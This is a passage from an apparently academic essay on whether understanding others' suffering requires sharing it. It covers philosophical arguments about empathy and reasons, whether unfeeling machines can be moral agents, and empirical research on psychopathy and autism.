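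A man so ashamed of something he has done that he wants to be miserable is a harder case, because wanting the misery doesn't seem to cheer him up. Gularte could reply that the man values his misery as a punishment and not for what it is. That is probably right, but it shows that the conclusion is narrow, because people nearly always judge suffering as something else, such as a punishment, a warning or a step towards winning a medal, and the argument doesn't rule out welcoming it as any of these.

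### Eliphaz, Bildad and Job

The second half of the argument is that understanding someone else's suffering is enough like having it for the same limits to apply. Gularte asks us to suppose that Mary sees a blue sky, returns to her room and completely forgets how it looked. She now understands blue less well than she did outside, but she understands it better again if she vividly remembers the sky. He infers that people fully understand an experience only while having it, remembering it vividly or imagining it. Philosophers use the term *phenomenal concept* for a way of thinking about an experience that uses the experience itself, or a memory or imagining of it.

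Gularte uses three characters from the Bible to show what this adds when the experience is someone else's. Job bites into an over-ripe apple, which is unpleasantly soft and mealy. His friends Eliphaz and Bildad both vividly remember that sensation. Eliphaz recalls it and thinks, in words, that Job is having an experience of that type. Bildad doesn't need the words, because he thinks about Job's experience through the remembered sensation itself. He is like a reader so absorbed in a biography that she imagines each event happening to its subject, without telling herself that it happened.

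Gularte thinks Eliphaz could have his thought with only the dimmest sense that other people exist and have experiences. Bildad comes much closer to appreciating that an experience like this is actually happening to someone. Using one's own experience to represent another is familiar from memory. When I remember a meal I ate last week, the taste I imagine now stands for the one I had then. Bildad uses his own experience in the same way to represent someone else's.

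Suppose Job is grieving and Caligula wants to savour his grief. To represent it fully, Caligula has to feel something just as unpleasant. Suppose Job's grief is unpleasant to degree 60. Caligula imagines it perfectly but also feels delight of degree 20, so his state as a whole is unpleasant only to degree 40. According to Gularte, he is then representing something milder than Job's grief, and he can represent the grief accurately only by giving up the delight.

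To get from this to the badness of suffering, Gularte adds the principle that something is objectively bad if anyone who fully understood it would necessarily be disposed to be against it for what it is. He points out that many moral sceptics accept this principle, since they deny that anything is objectively bad on the grounds that they think nothing could meet this condition.

But a nurse could represent a patient's pain perfectly while feeling relieved that the morphine has just arrived. Her relief would make her overall state less unpleasant than his, so by the same standard she would no longer fully understand his pain. If her relief can be set aside because it isn't part of what she is imagining, it is hard to see why Caligula's delight can't be set aside too. Gularte says that feelings within one unified mind always affect its overall balance, and that otherwise only a sealed-off part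 of Caligula would understand. But the nurse also has one mind, so her relief would have to count as well. This doesn't refute Gularte's conclusion, since he never says that everyone who is against suffering fully understands it. It does mean that caring people can also have an incomplete understanding of suffering, so this can't be all that is wrong with the callous.

### Being in touch and being acquainted

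Colin Marshall gives a related account in *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018). He argues that being "in touch" with something takes more than having true beliefs about it. Someone looking at a mountain, for example, is in touch with its shape in a way that someone reading its measurements isn't. Pain includes an urge to make it stop, so Marshall thinks that only a person who feels some of that urge, as compassionate people do, is in touch with another's pain.

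Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, relies on Bertrand Russell's idea that we know some things by being directly aware of them, which is different from knowing truths about them. He quotes Street, who used the phrase "Holy Grail" for an account of exactly what mistake the indifferent person makes. Atiq thinks earlier accounts, such as Kant's, appeal to claims that only people already convinced of morality's importance will find compelling. Philosophers have defended knowledge by acquaintance for reasons unrelated to ethics, so a moral sceptic can't dismiss it as something invented to prove him wrong.

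Suppose the agent in the kitchen could be directly aware of the stranger's pain and her aversion to it, rather than copies of them. Atiq argues that nothing in how they feel would mark them as hers. Hume reported that when he looked into himself he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or pain, and never a self that had them. So the agent would feel the aversion as its own and want the stranger's pain to stop. Atiq finds it conceivable that two people who shared a brain could share a single headache. He mentions the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana, whose brains are connected by a band of tissue and who both cry when one is hurt. Their crying can't show whether they feel one pain or two similar ones, but it makes a shared pain seem less far-fetched.

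Even if Atiq is right about this case, the resulting motive may not be concern for the other person. If my neighbour and I shared a headache, I would give her an aspirin for the same reason I take one myself. I'd be trying to end her pain, but perhaps only because it was also mine.

Atiq also accepts that nobody is ever acquainted with another person's suffering in this way. Empathy only approximates this acquaintance, by producing an unpleasant feeling in the person who empathizes. Even the kindest nurse therefore lacks this knowledge, as Caligula does, and the two can differ only in how close they come to it and how they respond.

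### Helping or looking away

Most people can remember burning themselves while sitting comfortably. If a memory had to hurt as much as the burn to count as full understanding, hardly anyone would ever fully understand another person's pain. Gularte allows that we can't know when we have matched the other person's pain exactly. He thinks it is enough for full understanding to represent their experience as suffering of some definite degree, even if we get the degree wrong. He also concedes that we don't need full understanding for most purposes.

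That concession matters for the non-empathic agent, which has burned itself before and so, unlike Mary in her room, knows what a burn feels like. If it could call up that pain and use it to think about the stranger's, as Bildad does, it would be feeling something like her pain because she felt it, and so would have affective empathy. It therefore has to think about her as Eliphaz thinks about Job. Eliphaz knows what the experience is like, knows that Job is having it, and can reason correctly about both. It is hard to name a fact he has missed. Gularte says that Eliphaz doesn't fully *appreciate* that Job is as much a subject as he is, which is close to Nagel's charge of solipsism. Eliphaz can reply, as the egoist does, that he appreciates it well enough and wants to know what follows from it.

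Even an agent that vividly imagines another's pain may feel only personal distress, which it can end by ceasing to imagine the pain. Someone who can't bear a charity's film about a famine can send money, but can also find relief by changing the channel.

Atiq answers that people who help instead of disengaging show a kind of intellectual courage, and compares them to people who are immune to wishful thinking. Changing the channel only relieves a viewer's distress, while sending money also changes the fact that upset her.

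This explains well what is wrong with looking away in order not to know. But a surgeon may put a patient's pain out of her mind to keep her hands steady, without deceiving herself. Courage also doesn't guarantee help. A war photographer can look at suffering all day and do nothing to relieve it, perhaps for good reasons. Atiq's argument assumes that the aversion outweighs the person's other desires. When it doesn't outweigh them, she can face the truth about someone's pain without helping him.

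### Whether the missing feeling would give a reason

An agent without feelings can't imagine the stranger's pain as Bildad would. If Gularte is right that the agent would be against her pain if it could imagine it that way, does that give the agent a reason to fetch ice now?

In Bernard Williams's example, a man who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it, because he wouldn't want to if he knew what it was. Perhaps an agent without feelings likewise has a reason to help someone in pain, because it would want to if it knew what pain was. But telling the man about the petrol doesn't change his basic wants, since he wanted gin all along, whereas making the agent feel pain would give it an aversion it had never had.

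A new feeling doesn't always reveal a reason that was already there. Someone who has never smoked can't know from the inside what a smoker's craving is like, and if she felt one, she would want a cigarette. That doesn't give her a reason to smoke today. Gularte could reply that a craving is directed at cigarettes, while his argument concerns attitudes to the experience itself. The difference is real, but the example still shows that "you would want this if you felt what she feels" isn't enough without grounds for trusting the feeling.

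Kahane's account would provide such grounds. If the woman who burns herself for the first time discovers that pain is bad, rather than merely starting to dislike it, then pain was bad before she felt it. Whether that badness gives everyone a reason to relieve pain is a further question, but if it does, agents that can't feel pain have that reason too. An agent can have a reason it doesn't see, as someone asleep in a burning house has a reason to leave. The appeal to understanding therefore explains why an affectless agent can't see the reason. The reason itself has to come from the badness of pain, and it would be an external reason unless the agent already had an aim that relieving pain would serve. The same holds for a non-conscious agent, which has no experience with which to represent anyone else's.

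### Relying on people who have felt pain

An agent without feelings could ask someone whether burns are awful and take their word for it. Similarly, a woman born without a sense of smell can learn from her housemates that the kitchen bin stinks, and take it out.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an agent can know its obligations without knowing what pain feels like. An agent that lacked only this knowledge would still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes what they do, and that causing it is bad. Semler points out that people often understand why something matters without having been through it. Someone who has never been a refugee can see that being one is morally significant, and we can know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like.

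As Semler recognizes, the people in these examples have all suffered in some way. An affectless agent hasn't, so it has to take more on trust, including the claim that causing pain is bad. People who have been burned are experts on how burns feel and how bad they are for the person burned, but not obviously on whether one person's burn gives *another* person a reason to act. Egoists have been burned too, and they deny that it does.

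Testimony can still count as evidence for an agent without empathy. Most people who know what pain is like think that other people's pain is worth relieving, and the agent might reasonably give their view a good deal of weight. If it already wants to do whatever it has most reason to do, even a modest probability that they are right would justify a small effort to relieve someone's pain. Without some such aim, it could believe the testimony and still not act.

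Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should take moral beliefs on trust. Alison Hills (2009) imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat until a reliable friend tells her that it is wrong. Eleanor believes her friend without further thought. Hills holds that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why. To understand, she would need to be able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and draw the right conclusions about similar cases.

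An agent without feelings could do much of this. It could explain that the burn will keep the stranger awake, work out that a scald over her whole arm would be worse, and conclude that it shouldn't let the dog near the pan either. It would run out of explanations only when asked what is so bad about hurting, and people who have been burned can't say much about that either.

Relying on testimony also seems compatible with valuing someone for her own sake. A colour-blind man who wants to give his sister flowers in her favourite shade has to ask the florist which ones they are. He can't see what she will enjoy about them, but he is still choosing them for her sake. Similarly, an agent that wanted the stranger to be well could rely on her to tell it what hurts and what helps, though her testimony couldn't give it that concern in the first place.

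### Nietzsche's doubt

Not everyone who has suffered says that suffering is bad. Friedrich Nietzsche thought that a person who affirmed her life would have to affirm its suffering as well. Delon, in *Strangers to ourselves*, interprets him as holding that an episode of suffering is valuable when it can become part of an aesthetically compelling story of achievement that required overcoming resistance. A polar explorer's frostbite might be an example. On this view, how a pain feels doesn't settle how good or bad it is, because that depends on its place in a larger story, which may not be finished yet.

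Delon himself argues that introspection is too unreliable to show that suffering is bad in itself. If he is right, Kahane's woman may be mistaken about what she learned from her burn, and the affectless agent can't rely on anyone else's introspection either.

Parfit thought all suffering bad, both for the sufferer and impersonally. A defender of his view can reply that suffering makes a story of achievement compelling only because it is bad, since nobody would admire the explorer as much if frostbite were pleasant. Delon answers that suffering contributes by being a feeling of resistance, which stimulates a feeling of power, and not by being bad. But Gularte could accept much of what Nietzsche says about explorers, because he allows that people can value suffering as a step towards something else and denies only that they can value it for what it is.

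Doubts about introspection are more convincing for subtle feelings than for the pain of a fresh burn. A guest may be unsure whether she really enjoyed a party, but she is unlikely to doubt that her burned hand hurts. Introspection is a less certain guide to whether pain is bad in itself, and Delon is right to raise this doubt.

Still, Nietzsche's view gives an indifferent agent little excuse not to help. Delon notes that Nietzsche didn't think everyone could turn suffering into something good, and a burn from picking up a hot pan by mistake is unlikely to become anything good. Even if it could, that would be up to the stranger who was burned, so the agent could offer her ice and let her decide.

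### Machines without feeling

Véliz and Semler disagree about whether a machine without feeling could be a moral agent, something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that it couldn't. She doubts that a zombie that had never felt pain would be responding to someone's reason if it stepped off their foot because they said it hurt. In her view, an unfeeling machine's "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. She thinks a moral agent must have felt some pain, but not every kind, since people who have never given birth can empathize with a woman in labour.

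Semler asks why a little experience should make so much difference to whether an agent is responsible. A zombie that harmed someone could explain why this was wrong and offer her compensation, and Semler sees no good reason to deny that it was responsible. Semler admits that the argument is partly speculative, because no such being exists.

Véliz seems right that some experience of suffering helps in understanding it. Anyone who has suffered at all knows that an experience can be awful in itself, and can learn from others which experiences are like that. But a machine that understood suffering less well might still help someone because she was hurt, as the affectless agent could.

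Neither argument settles what present systems are like. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a machine without feeling could in principle have a sense of justice, but they don't believe current systems have one. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Yalçin (2026) describe the empathy that language models show in words as impressive, but add that work on these models, like earlier work on robots, has focused on expressing empathy rather than feeling it.

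## Whether psychopathy is a failure to understand or a failure to care

Caligula and the unfeeling machine are imaginary, but some real people seem to know that others suffer and not to mind. Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, retells the story of Dan, a well-liked media figure with the typical signs of psychopathy, a personality disorder that combines shallow emotions and a lack of guilt with manipulative and often criminal behaviour. At his best friend's funeral in high school, Dan noticed that everyone else was crying and that he felt nothing. Before he went to sleep that night, he worked out that he wouldn't miss his parents either.

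Denham calls the psychopath an "affective solipsist", someone who knows that other people have aims but doesn't usually treat those aims as reasons to act. Dan never doubted that the mourners were sad, so he was a practical solipsist rather than an epistemic one.

Whether people like Dan are a problem for Nagel and the Kantians depends on how well such people understand morality and reason about what to do.

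| | They reason well | They reason badly |
|---|---|---|
| **They understand that hurting people is wrong** | Understanding and reasoning can fail to move someone | They may be unable to act on what they understand |
| **They don't understand it** | Moral understanding takes something besides reasoning, probably feeling | Bad reasoning may explain the misunderstanding |

Hume's followers would readily accept either result in the first column. Moral rationalists, who think morality is part of being reasonable, would find the second column much easier to explain.

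### Who counts as a psychopath

Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with the revised Psychopathy Checklist. They interview the person, read the files, and give a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each of twenty items, such as superficial charm, callousness and impulsivity. Wonderly writes in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that a total of 30 is enough for a diagnosis, that the average person scores about 4, and that psychopaths make up less than 1% of the population.

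The cut-off is partly a convention, and some European researchers use 26. *Moral identity in psychopathy* (2010) notes that current research suggests psychopathic traits lie on a continuum. Many researchers therefore give questionnaires to students or other volunteers and look for trends, although few of these volunteers would come near a diagnosis.

The checklist covers two rather different groups of traits. One is emotional and interpersonal, including shallow feeling and lack of remorse, and the other is an impulsive and antisocial way of life. Because callousness is itself on the list, we should expect people with high scores to care little about others. We also cannot use psychopathy to learn whether people who lack affective empathy must also lack concern, since clinicians identify it in people who seem to lack both.

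Psychopathy can also involve more than a lack of feeling for others. Wonderly quotes a rapist with a high psychopathy score who knew that his victims were frightened but said he didn't really understand it: "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." If he was telling the truth, he differs from the non-empathic agent in the kitchen, which knows from its own burns how bad a burn is. Using Mill's argument from analogy, he would have rightly concluded that his victims were afraid, but wrongly concluded that their fear wasn't so bad.

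### Pulling hair and talking in class

The best-known test of moral understanding in psychopathy began as a test for children. A child hears about different kinds of bad behaviour and says whether each would be acceptable if someone in charge allowed it. Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but deny that a teacher could make it acceptable to pull someone's hair. They seem to grasp that moral rules, unlike conventions, don't depend on authority.

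In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair gave the test to ten offenders with psychopathy and ten without. The psychopathic offenders tended not to draw the distinction. They said that nothing on the list would be acceptable, whoever allowed it, rather than treating hitting people as a mere breach of convention, as one might have expected. The usual explanation is that people who don't empathize with victims can't see that suffering is a reason not to hurt someone, whatever the rules. To them, hitting a waiter and wearing pyjamas to a restaurant would both be just things one isn't supposed to do.

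Men in custody may condemn everything simply because it is a safe way to make a good impression. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, also point out that young offenders with psychopathic traits seem to make the opposite mistake, judging most things permissible. It is hard to see why the same emotional deficit would make teenagers too lenient and adults too strict.

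Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the test so that condemning everything wouldn't help. They told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list were wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which ones. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, though IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

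Their version has its own weakness, because a prisoner could pass just by knowing how other people would sort the acts. An atheist who went to a Catholic school may be able to sort sins into mortal and venial without believing in either. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an attempt to separate this kind of knowledge from people's own moral judgments. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they found various acts acceptable, and asked other workers whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ somewhat from others both in what they condemn and in what they think society condemns.

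### What they would do, and what they call acceptable

Cima and colleagues used moral dilemmas instead. In some, a person can save several lives by harming someone at a distance, for example by flipping a switch that diverts a runaway trolley. In others, he has to harm someone with his own hands, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Most people are much more willing to flip the switch than to push the man.

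The researchers gave 21 dilemmas to 14 offenders with psychopathy and 23 without, all from a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 healthy men. A stress test confirmed that the psychopathic men had unusually flat emotional responses, because their levels of the stress hormone cortisol, unlike the other men's, didn't rise significantly. Yet all three groups accepted hands-on harms less often than other harms, with no significant difference between the groups. They also gave similar answers when asked directly how important it is to keep promises or not to steal.

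The first half of the paper's title goes a little beyond this result, because the researchers asked "Would you do it?" for each dilemma, not whether it would be right. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students both questions in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone to save others, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The dilemmas also didn't measure whether anyone cared, so the evidence for the second half of the title came from the men's diagnoses and crimes.

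The Dutch study could easily have missed a small difference, because it compared only 14 psychopathic men with 35 healthy men. In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) combined 27 samples with a total of 4,376 participants. They found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgement, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the true difference is that small, a study of the Dutch study's size would detect it only about one time in seven.

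The correlation of 0.14 may be an overestimate, since it was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, though this difference could be due to chance. The dilemma studies also counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as unusual judgement. By that standard, a utilitarian philosopher who decides after long reflection that he would push the man off the footbridge has the same deficit as a psychopath. In studies of how people reason about dilemmas, the correlation was only 0.10 and not statistically significant.

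Marshall and colleagues also examined the weight people give to different moral concerns. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of –0.26) but about as much weight to loyalty as other people did. The researchers treat this as a difference in priorities rather than a deficit in understanding, which seems closer to a failure to care.

The studies' results varied a lot around these averages, and most of that variation was not due to chance. Psychopathy may be too mixed a category to have a single effect. In a study of offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that total psychopathy scores were unrelated to moral decisions, but that different components of the score predicted opposing decisions.

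### Whether people who feel less hurt others more

Adults with little empathy seem to be only slightly more aggressive than others. In *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression*, Vachon, Lynam and Johnson (2014) combined 106 results from adults, including students and criminals, and found a correlation of –0.11 between empathy and aggression. It was –0.20 for verbal aggression, –0.12 for physical aggression and –0.09 for sexual aggression. If sharing other people's pain were what keeps us from hurting them, the correlation should be much stronger.

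Part of the reason may be that researchers mostly measured empathy by asking people about themselves, which can be misleading. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026) found that people with more psychopathic traits rated themselves as much worse at working out what others feel, with a correlation of –0.54, but the correlation almost vanished when they took a test of this ability. They also reported sharing others' feelings less, and this agreed with their lower scores on the test of affective empathy. Poor measurement tends to make real relations look weaker, so the true link between empathy and aggression may be stronger than –0.11.

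Offending seems to be more closely linked to low cognitive empathy than to low affective empathy. *The relation between empathy and offending* (2014) covers 38 studies with 6,631 participants, in which offenders were 0.43 standard deviations below other people in cognitive empathy but only 0.19 below in affective empathy. Campos, Pasion and colleagues, in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, analysed 477 records and found a similar pattern in antisocial groups, with deficits of 0.43 in cognitive empathy and 0.11 in affective empathy. Some offenders may get into fights because they misread people, for example by taking a nervous glance for a threat. The agent in the kitchen reads people well, so it wouldn't have this problem.

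People with more psychopathic traits tend to have lower affective empathy. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (2025) puts the correlation at –0.35, a clear relation with many exceptions. For each correlation, the table shows the percentage of the time you would guess correctly whether someone is above or below average on one measure if you knew only whether they were above or below average on the other. With no correlation, you would be right half the time. The percentages assume that both measures follow a bell curve.

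| Relation | Correlation | How often the guess would be right |
|---|---|---|
| More aggression with less empathy (Vachon and colleagues) | –0.11 | 54% |
| More unusual moral judgement with more psychopathic traits (Marshall and colleagues) | 0.14 | 54% |
| Less weight on harm with more psychopathic traits (Marshall and colleagues) | –0.26 | 58% |
| Less affective empathy with more psychopathic traits (*Cold hearts and dark minds*) | –0.35 | 61% |

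Few people in these studies can have lacked affective empathy completely, so the figures are about people who share others' feelings somewhat less than average. We can't infer from them how someone who had never shared a feeling would behave. But within the normal range, low empathy alone is a poor predictor of cruelty. Many people who feel little when others are hurt presumably have other reasons not to hurt them, such as principle, habit, fear of prison or simply having no wish to.

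### An ability that people seldom use

A man who is unmoved by someone's pain may be unable to respond to it, or he may be able to but not do so unless something prompts him. The difference may show only when he is prompted. Similarly, someone who can read a map but never looks at one may get lost as often as someone who can't read maps, and the difference appears only when a friend hands them a map and asks the way.

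In a 2013 brain-imaging study of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men, Harma Meffert and colleagues tried to find out whether psychopathy is a failure to understand or a failure to care. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes the part about pain. The men first watched clips of someone's hand being hurt, with no instructions. They then watched again while trying to imagine what the person was feeling, and finally experienced something similar on their own hands.

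When men without psychopathy simply watched, their brains responded partly as they did when their own hands hurt. This overlap was smaller in the men with psychopathy. But when the researchers asked them to imagine what the person felt, their responses became much more like the other men's.

Lindsey Drayton and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern when they gave 106 male prisoners a computer task. Each prisoner saw a figure standing in a room with dots on the walls and had to say how many dots he himself could see. People are usually slower at this when the figure can see a different number, as though they can't help taking its point of view. Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores slowed down less, although they could take the figure's point of view when asked to.

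Neither result is conclusive. Activity in the same brain areas doesn't prove that the men felt anything, and paying close attention to a clip showing pain could change the response even if they didn't share the pain. Some psychologists also doubt that the dots measure perspective-taking, because people can also slow down when an arrow replaces the figure. Still, both results count against the simple idea that people with psychopathy lack the capacity to respond to others.

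If people with psychopathy can imagine what others feel, perhaps they seldom do so spontaneously because they aren't interested in others. Their lack of empathy would then be as much a result of not caring as a cause of it. Caring can affect what people notice, as when a mother sleeps through traffic but wakes when her baby coughs. To test this explanation, researchers would have to get people with psychopathy to imagine others' feelings regularly for months and see whether they became kinder.

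On Bernard Williams's theory of reasons, a man who would want to stop hurting his wife if he vividly imagined her pain has an internal reason to stop now, even if he never imagines it. Meffert's participants could apparently imagine pain when asked, but nobody measured whether they then wanted it to end, so it is unclear whether they had such a reason. It would be premature to assume that nothing could change them. Berg, Smith and colleagues (2013) note that the popular claim that psychotherapy makes psychopaths worse comes mainly from one methodologically limited study.

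### Whether their reasoning is impaired as well

The philosopher Shaun Nichols used Blair's results to argue against rationalism. Young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities can tell moral rules from conventions, but psychopaths, who reason much better, seemed unable to. Nichols concluded that psychopaths have an emotional deficit. In his view, our core moral judgements depend on rules against things that would upset us anyway, and a person who isn't upset by suffering can't make such judgements properly. Jesse Prinz called psychopathy "the perfect test case" for his view that emotions are necessary for moral judgement.

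The later studies weaken this argument, because psychopaths may understand morality better than Blair's test suggested. But many rationalists also accept motivational internalism, the view that anyone who judges an act to be wrong must be at least somewhat motivated not to do it. If psychopaths sincerely judge that hurting people is wrong but have no motivation to avoid it, they are real amoralists, and motivational internalism is false.

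A safer reply for rationalists is that psychopaths don't reason well. Wonderly repeats a story from the psychologist Robert Hare about a man who was on his way to a party, decided to buy beer and realized he had left his wallet at home. He didn't want to walk back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, badly injuring the attendant. The robbery was a terrible thing to do to the attendant, and it also showed very poor reasoning about how to get beer.

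Heidi Maibom argues that such failures are typical. Psychopaths are impulsive, overestimate their abilities, and often persist with behaviour that no longer brings rewards. She thinks these traits make them worse at choosing means to their ends and at asking whether everyone could act on the principle they are following, which is Kant's test for actions. Jeanette Kennett, who contrasts psychopathy with autism, adds that a psychopath may plan to become an athlete and, later the same day, plan to become a doctor, without preparing for either. She thinks a rational agent must be able to step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.

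Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti defend psychopaths' rationality against part of this criticism. They think that psychopaths in some experiments miss information about which means would work, but are fully able to choose means they know about. Similarly, a driver who misses a road sign because she is watching the car in front hasn't reasoned badly about her route.

Poor planning is also unlikely to explain callousness. A compulsive gambler may ruin himself and still love his children. Impulsiveness might explain why Hare's man attacked the attendant, but not why such a man would feel no remorse the next day. Burghart, Schmidt and Mier (2024), in *Executive functions in psychopathy*, combined 50 studies with 5,694 participants and found small deficits in planning and self-control. These deficits were associated with the impulsive and antisocial traits, but not with the emotional and interpersonal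 ones. People who are cold but not impulsive, who most resemble the agent in the kitchen, may therefore plan as well as anyone.

Maibom's other argument is more promising for rationalists. If people normally learn moral rules partly through punishment, and someone with little fear learns less from it, then a lack of emotion may impair moral understanding by making those rules harder to learn. Kennett similarly appeals to the role Kant gave moral feeling. But a rationalist who accepts this concedes a good deal to Hume's followers, since both sides then agree that human beings need certain feelings to be moral. They disagree only about whether those feelings provide our moral aims or help us respond to reasons that exist independently of them.

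### The words and the music

Denham thinks it is a mistake to ask whether psychopathy is a failure of understanding or of feeling, because moral understanding normally involves both. She imagines someone with brain damage who can't see pictures as pictures. With a very long rule book, he could in principle work out from the positions of the lines that a painting shows a bowl of fruit. He would then have a true belief about the painting without ever seeing the fruit in it.

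Following Iris Murdoch, Denham argues that moral judgement at its best is more like seeing the fruit. She writes that Dan "knew the words of morality but did not hear its music". Someone who judges by rules alone would get the textbook cases right, as many psychopaths do, but make strange mistakes elsewhere. This fits some of the interviews that Wonderly quotes. One man described kidnapping, raping and killing a woman, then told his interviewer that the secret of a good relationship was "caring, communication and compassion".

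Such remarks are hard to interpret, since the man may have been lying, joking or trying to charm his interviewer. Kennett and Cordelia Fine treat this kind of evidence as a sign that psychopaths don't make genuine moral judgements. Adina Roskies replies that psychopaths' moral concepts may be impaired but still be moral concepts. Her view seems reasonable, since a person can have a shaky grasp of justice and still know that it is unjust to jail an innocent man.

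Wonderly observes that much of this dispute depends on whether the two sides can agree on a test of moral judgement that doesn't already assume an answer. If a person counts as judging an act wrong only when the judgement motivates him, no psychopath could be a counterexample to motivational internalism. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* proposes a test based on the distinction that criminal law in many places draws between knowing that an act is wrong and appreciating that it is. The test would measure psychopaths' implicit moral attitudes to find out whether they appreciate wrongness. This would at least avoid relying on what practised liars say about themselves.

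On present evidence, psychopathy looks more like a failure to care than a failure to understand, though psychopaths do have some gaps in understanding. But even if a psychopath understood and reasoned perfectly and was still unmoved, that wouldn't settle whether he had a reason to spare his victim. The experiments measure only what moves people to act, so Nagel and Bernard Williams could agree about every test score and brain scan and still disagree about his reasons.

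## Whether concern for others can exist without shared feeling

People with psychopathy seem to lack both affective empathy and concern, so a better test of whether concern depends on affective empathy would be someone who cares about other people without sharing their feelings. If such people exist, an agent without affective empathy could aim at other people's good, and even Hume's followers would agree that it then had a reason to help.

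### Kennett's argument from autism

In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, Kennett (2002) argued that some autistic people are conscientious despite lacking empathy. Psychopaths' amorality is commonly attributed to a lack of empathy. But psychologists have also described autistic people as lacking empathy, and autistic people are often worse than psychopaths at working out what others think. Since many autistic people have strong moral concerns, Kennett concluded that psychopaths must lack something else. She called it "reverence for reason", which is roughly Kant's idea of acting from duty, and held that it is the core moral motive.

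Much of Kennett's evidence came from autistic people's accounts of their own lives. Temple Grandin, an autistic animal scientist, built up a mental library of "videos" of how people behave and replayed them until she could predict what someone would do next. Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer, described meeting someone who was sobbing with grief and couldn't answer questions. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that doing something would be better than doing nothing, but had to work out that the thing to do was touch the person. Kennett took this as a sign of an explicit concern to do the right thing. If she was right, some real people are like Kant's cold benefactor.

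The story doesn't reveal Sinclair's motive, however. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, lists three possible motives, of which only the first is reverence for reason. Sinclair may have wanted to do what was right, may have wanted to do what people normally do when someone cries, or may have been moved by the tears and wanted to comfort the person.

Even a wish to do what is right isn't quite concern as defined here. A man might visit his aunt every Sunday because he promised to, and be relieved when she cancels. He is dutiful and may respect her, but he doesn't necessarily want her to have company.

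### Four claims that can't all be true

Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith turned Kennett's challenge into a paradox, which Driver (2010), in *Caring and Empathy*, sets out as four claims:

1. Empathy is the only source of morality.
2. People who have no empathy should have no morality.
3. Autistic people lack empathy.
4. Autistic people have a sense of morality.

Kennett rejects the first claim and thinks this counts against Hume. Victoria McGeer also rejects it, but denies that a Humean has to accept it, since feelings other than empathy could support morality. She points to the strong desire for order that many autistic people report. Rules make a confusing social world easier to manage, so people who find it confusing have good reason to want everyone to follow them. McGeer distinguishes three kinds of concern that can move people morally: compassion for others, concern about one's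 place in society, and concern about one's place in a larger, "cosmic" order. Someone who feels little compassion might still care a good deal about their place in the cosmic order.

A love of order can make people reliable. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience*, which builds on McGeer's work, argues that autistic people generally care about justifying their actions to others but depend less on others' approval. Applying rules consistently can then protect them from the influence of bad company. A clerk who follows the rules on fair treatment may keep following them after everyone else in the office starts taking bribes. But she might do so because a falsified ledger bothers her, without caring much about the people bribery would harm.

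Michael Slote, who bases morality on empathic caring, rejects either the third claim or the fourth, depending on the autistic person. He thinks some autistic people have empathy, and mentions their attachment to animals. He thinks others are trying to fit in or please people, which he doesn't count as real moral motivation. This makes his theory hard to test, because no autistic person could be a counterexample if every one who acts well has either hidden empathy or the wrong motive.

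Driver offers sentimentalists, who base morality on feeling, a better defence. She thinks that catching other people's emotions was never essential to their view. A triage doctor, for example, would be useless if she felt what every patient felt, so she has to dampen her responses to do her job. What matters to Driver is that people care about others and can step back from their feelings to endorse or correct them. She thinks autistic people do both, although they may have trouble finding out what others want. Her defence keeps the Humean view of morality but drops the requirement of shared feeling, which an agent without affective empathy could not meet.

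In *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency*, the philosopher Dana Nelkin tries to explain why many autistic people are morally accountable and psychopaths may not be. She looks for the difference in the kind of empathy each group lacks. Bollard takes the same approach and rejects the third claim outright.

### What autistic people miss and what they share

According to Bollard, psychopaths have good cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while autistic people have the reverse. In one study she cites, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than the others to notice the distress. When it was obvious enough for them to notice, they responded with emotion and comforted the parent as often as the other children did.

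Isabel Dziobek and colleagues found something similar in 2008. They showed photographs of people to autistic adults, who were worse than other adults at inferring what the people felt. But once the researchers told them the right answer, the autistic adults' emotional reactions were as strong as the others'. These results suggest that autistic people often fail to respond because they have missed how someone feels. If so, they are nearly the opposite of the agent in the kitchen, which knows that the stranger is hurt and feels nothing about it.

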